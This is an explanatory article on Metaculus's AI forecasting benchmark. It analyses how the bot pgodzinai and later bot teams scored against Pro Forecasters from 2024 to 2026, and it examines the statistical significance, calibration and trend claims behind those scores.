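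By fall 2025 most bot makers had switched to frontier models, the most capable available at the time. Of the 39 who answered that season's survey, 34 used one. Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone has a good model. In a review of 11 of its own analyses, Metaculus (2026) found that the top five bots with scaffolding beat the comparable simple bot by 5 to 11 Peer points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress, with a range of 6 to 12 months. This probably overstates the usual benefit, because the top five bots are likely to have had some luck as well as good scaffolding.

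The same review supports two of Godzin's choices from 2024. Bots that used more research sources tended to score higher in fall 2025. Prize winners averaged 1.75 sources and other respondents 1.00, although no single search service was consistently best. Most winners (86%) combined several forecasts. Neither finding proves that these choices raised scores, since a maker who pays for a second news service may be more careful in other ways.

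In spring 2026, for the first time, no template bot reached the top ten. The best one, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th. Metaculus takes this as a sign that scaffolding is improving, but newer models may explain part of the result, because other bot makers could upgrade during the season while the template bots stayed the same. Of the ten highest-placed makers who answered the survey, nine were using the newer GPT-5.4.

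## How pgodzinai compared with the Pro Forecasters

Pgodzinai was the best bot of the quarter, but the Pros were probably better. On the questions that both answered, which had a combined weight of 96, pgodzinai's average Head-to-head score against the Pro median was −8.9 (95% confidence interval −18.8 to 1). The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

### How big the gap was

A score of −8.9 means pgodzinai typically gave the actual outcome about 9% less probability than the Pros did, for example 73% where they gave 80%.

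Metaculus illustrates the score with events that have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time. Suppose a second forecaster says either 30% or 70%, at random. Half the time, the second forecaster leans the wrong way and scores 100 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or −51. The other half of the time, the score is 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or +34. The second forecaster therefore loses an average of just under 9 points per question.

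The opponent in this example is a perfect forecaster, but the Pros were not perfect. Against such an opponent, pgodzinai could expect to lose those 9 points plus whatever the Pros would lose.

On the other hand, the Pro median was hard to beat because it combined ten people's judgment. A typical Pro would have done worse alone. Pgodzinai also averaged several answers, but they came from only two LLMs, so their errors were probably more alike than the Pros' errors. Metaculus didn't publish a comparison with individual Pros for Q4.

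### Why the result doesn't show equal skill

A p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence against equal skill, so it doesn't support the claim that the bot matched the Pros. The data fit a true gap of almost 18 points as well as they fit no gap, because both are the same distance from the estimate of −8.9.

The tournament was also too small to detect a gap of this size reliably. The interval implies a standard error of about 5 points. If the Pros really were 9 points better, a tournament like this one would produce a statistically significant result only about two times in five. With the same average and scatter, about 120 weighted questions would have made the result statistically significant.

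The best forecaster can easily lose a short tournament. Lu cites a simulation in which a forecaster with a lot of random error beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

The label "not significant" depended on the choice of test. Metaculus used a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test of whether the Pros were better, which Metaculus reported for the second quarter of 2025, would have halved the Q4 p-value to about 0.04, below the usual 5% threshold. Switching tests after seeing the results would have been bad practice, but the evidence is clearly close to the threshold.

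The Pro median also beat all 32 bots that answered more than half of the Pros' questions by weight, and 29 of those differences were significant. As in Q3, these comparisons were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

Lu's data allow a rough outside check. They include 130 questions from October and November 2024, 41 of which the expert forecasters also answered. The experts' average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.122, compared with 0.177 for GPT-4o and 0.180 for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models Godzin used. The difference is in the same direction as in Metaculus's result. But the models' averages cover all 130 questions, and the experts' standard error was 0.031, so this gap could be due to chance too.

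The evidence is weaker for Lu's broader conclusion that even newer models were significantly less accurate than the experts. Lu compares the experts' median score across questions, 0.0225, with an average of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, but a few bad misses raise an average much more than a median. The experts' average on the main set of questions was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered fewer than half of those questions.

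### Calibration and discrimination

Metaculus found that pgodzinai and the Pros were both well calibrated in Q4, but the Pros discriminated better between questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No. Pgodzinai's average forecast was 26 percentage points higher on the Yes questions than on the No questions, compared with 44 points for the Pros.

About a third of these questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew nothing else and answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but with a discrimination of zero. A forecaster who gave 100% to every event that happened and 0% to the rest would have had a discrimination of 100 points. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, discrimination also equals the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. Neither pgodzinai nor the Pros were perfectly calibrated, but on this reading pgodzinai's forecasts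 explained about a quarter of the variation and the Pros' explained over two fifths.

Pgodzinai was particularly weak on events that happened. Its forecasts for them averaged 50% and were spread fairly evenly from low to high. For events that didn't happen, its forecasts averaged about 24%.

The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. The lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2%, compared with 7% for pgodzinai, and the highest fifth averaged 87%, compared with 76%. In Q3, some of the gap in discrimination might have arisen because the bots' forecasts tended to stay near 50%. That explanation fits pgodzinai less well, because it would have been visibly underconfident if its information had justified more extreme forecasts.

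The calibration test was not very sensitive, though, because each fifth covered only about 24 questions, and luck could easily move the share that resolved Yes by 10 points. Pgodzinai may have been a little too cautious without Metaculus being able to detect it.

### The biggest disagreements

Metaculus listed the five questions on which pgodzinai scored worst against the Pros and the five on which it scored best. The questions' wording is shortened here.

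| Question | pgodzinai | Pro median | Outcome | Head-to-head score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami's lowest December temperature never below Anchorage's highest | 12% | 86% | Yes | −196.9 |
| Virginia Beach home prices up at least 4% in a year | 20% | 75% | Yes | −132.2 |
| Donald Trump's net favorability above −4 on December 27 | 21% | 75% | Yes | −127.3 |
| Fewer than 275 whooping cough cases in New Zealand in weeks 51 and 52 | 23% | 78.5% | Yes | −122.7 |
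| "Hazardous" air in New Delhi for a third of late December | 20% | 60% | Yes | −109.9 |
| More than one dairy recall in December | 20% | 62% | No | +74.4 |
| At least one of two Andrea Bocelli concerts sells out | 36% | 75% | No | +94.0 |
| Nvidia has the world's largest market value at year's end | 3% | 72% | No | +124.3 |
| Another Trump cabinet pick drops out before January 1 | 20% | 80% | No | +138.6 |
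| At least 2 million Alabama residents in drought on December 31 | 37% | 91% | No | +194.6 |

On the Miami question, the event happened, so the score is 100 × ln(0.12 ÷ 0.86), or −196.9, where 0.12 is pgodzinai's probability and 0.86 is the Pros'. Metaculus doesn't explain the bot's mistake. The question was awkwardly worded, with one temperature having to "never be lower than" another. The LLMs may have read it backwards, since pgodzinai's 12% is close to the 14% that the Pros gave to the opposite outcome.

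Nvidia did not finish the year as the world's most valuable company, so that score compares the probabilities of No, which were 97% for pgodzinai and 28% for the Pros. The result is 100 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.28), or +124.3. Pgodzinai got this large gain from a factual error. Its comments put Nvidia's market value at $1.2 trillion, which made a 3% chance of Yes seem reasonable. The actual value was $3.6 trillion, as the Pros knew.

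If Nvidia had finished first, pgodzinai would have scored −318. If the Pros' 72% was right, pgodzinai's forecast had an expected score of about −194. The two possible scores differ by 442 points, enough to move an average over 96 questions by 4.6. So if that question counted in full, the opposite outcome would have lowered pgodzinai's average to about −13.5, and by a rough calculation the Pros' lead would have been statistically significant.

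Metaculus saw no systematic theme in these questions, though it thought the Pros generally found better information and pgodzinai's reasoning was quite good. But in all ten cases, pgodzinai's forecast was far below the Pros'. Godzin's prompt reminded the models that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes, so the bot may have forecast low when its searches missed the evidence for Yes. This is a guess, but it would fit both the Nvidia error and the bot's weak forecasts for events that happened.

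Metaculus also calculated that, if pgodzinai's forecasts on its five worst questions had been right, the chance of all five events happening would be less than 1 in 1,000. But Metaculus chose those questions after seeing the outcomes, and any forecaster will look bad on a list of their worst misses. The same calculation for the Pros on pgodzinai's five best questions gives about 1 in 2,000.

The ten scores nearly cancel out, adding up to −63. Even if all ten counted in full, that would average less than one point per question over the whole comparison, so most of the Pros' lead must have come from many smaller differences on the other questions.

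### Were bots "closing the gap"?

Metaculus published these results on February 19, 2025, under the headline "Bots Are Closing The Gap". The bots' score against the Pros rose from −11.3 in Q3 to −8.9 in Q4.

Metaculus said in its summary that this improvement was not statistically significant. The change was 2.4 points, and the two intervals imply that its standard error was about 7 points. If nothing had changed between the quarters, a difference at least this large would appear about three times in four.

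The Q3 and Q4 scores also aren't directly comparable, because the Q3 score was for the median of nine bots and the Q4 score was for pgodzinai alone. Metaculus had also deliberately asked more uncertain questions in Q4. The gap in discrimination didn't shrink, with the Pros leading by 15 points in Q3 and 18 in Q4.

There was better evidence that bots were improving in absolute terms, since Metaculus's GPT-4o template bot lost ground to its competitors. But that doesn't show the bots were catching up with the Pros, who could also have improved.

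Readers objected in the comments under the post. One wanted the summary to give the size of the difference or show the discrimination plots, because statistical significance depends so much on the number of questions. Another had skimmed the statement that the Pros were better "but not with statistical significance" and taken it to mean that bots were nearly as good, then noticed on a slower reading that a study with a single question could have produced the same statement. This reader doubted that the results supported the headline at all, because neither the Pros' lead nor the bots' improvement was significant.

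Metaculus conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic" and said it had got null results in both Q3 and Q4. This was wrong about Q3, when the Pros' lead was significant, as Liptay reported at the time. The two null results in the Q4 post were the Pros' lead that quarter and the change since Q3. Metaculus still thought −8.9 was impressive.

The second reader also asked how bots compared with ordinary forecasters. Metaculus answered that several were certainly better than the median forecaster on its site, but that the bot team was less accurate than the Community Prediction, though not significantly. This fits results from early 2025, when Metaculus entered its o1 template bot in the Quarterly Cup. The bot came 25th of 617, while the Community Prediction came third. The bot probably ranked higher partly because a program can easily answer every question and keep updating its forecasts, which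 many people don't do.

### The gap since 2024

The results of the next two tournaments contradicted the headline. The last column of the table excludes the numeric and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus introduced in 2025.

| Season | Bot team | Score against the Pros | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 bots | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | pgodzinai | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
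| Q1 2025 | 10 bots | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 bots | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 bots | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | −2.5 |
| Summer 2026 | 10 bots | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | not given |

Much of the drop in Q1 2025 came from the new multiple-choice questions, on which the bot team averaged −37.5. On yes-or-no questions, the team scored −9.8, almost the same as pgodzinai in Q4. Pgodzinai was one of the ten bots on the team in both quarters of 2025.

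Metaculus suggested that the Pros had also improved. They had practiced together for several quarters, and those Metaculus asked said teamwork and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. But the evidence for any trend was weak, because a constant true score of −15 would have fit all four results up to mid-2025.

In Metaculus' *Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament beat the...* (2024), 42 people together gave a 19% chance that a winning bot would outscore the Pros' combined forecast before the third quarter of 2025. The question resolved No.

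The large change came in spring 2026, when the bot team scored −1.25, almost 19 points better than in Q2 2025. By a rough calculation, that improvement was about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. However, the new score is not significantly better than pgodzinai's in Q4 2024, because pgodzinai's score was so uncertain.

The bots' forecasts had also become much more like the Pros' on individual questions. The standard deviation of the Head-to-head scores, calculated from the intervals, fell from about 49 points in Q4 2024 to about 18 in spring 2026. The spring interval is therefore much narrower, even though Metaculus used only 99 questions.

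Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The closest match to the Q4 comparison is the score of the top bot alone, which was −4.5.

Nine of the ten Pros also finished above every bot when Metaculus ranked the Pros and bots individually on the questions they shared. Pgodzinai, which placed seventh among the bots overall, again made the bot team but finished outside the top ten bots on the shared questions.

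By the summer the two sides were almost level, with the Pros leading by just 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), according to Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The p-value implies an interval from roughly 7 points in the Pros' favor to 6 in the bots'. The change since spring was not significant either (p = 0.784). Individual Pros were losing ground, however, and only four of the ten now finished above every bot. The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than that of the top ten bots.

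Other changes in the tournaments make it hard to measure progress since 2024 exactly. Metaculus picked harder questions for the Pros in Q4 2024, chose them by hand for variety in Q1 2025, and then began to sample them mostly at random. It also stopped weighting the Pros' questions. The timing changed too, and in spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question while the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, though the bots may have had fresher news.

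A separate benchmark gives a similar result. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems' results are more consistent with equality than with a clear AI lead. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because the Pros answer new questions each season.
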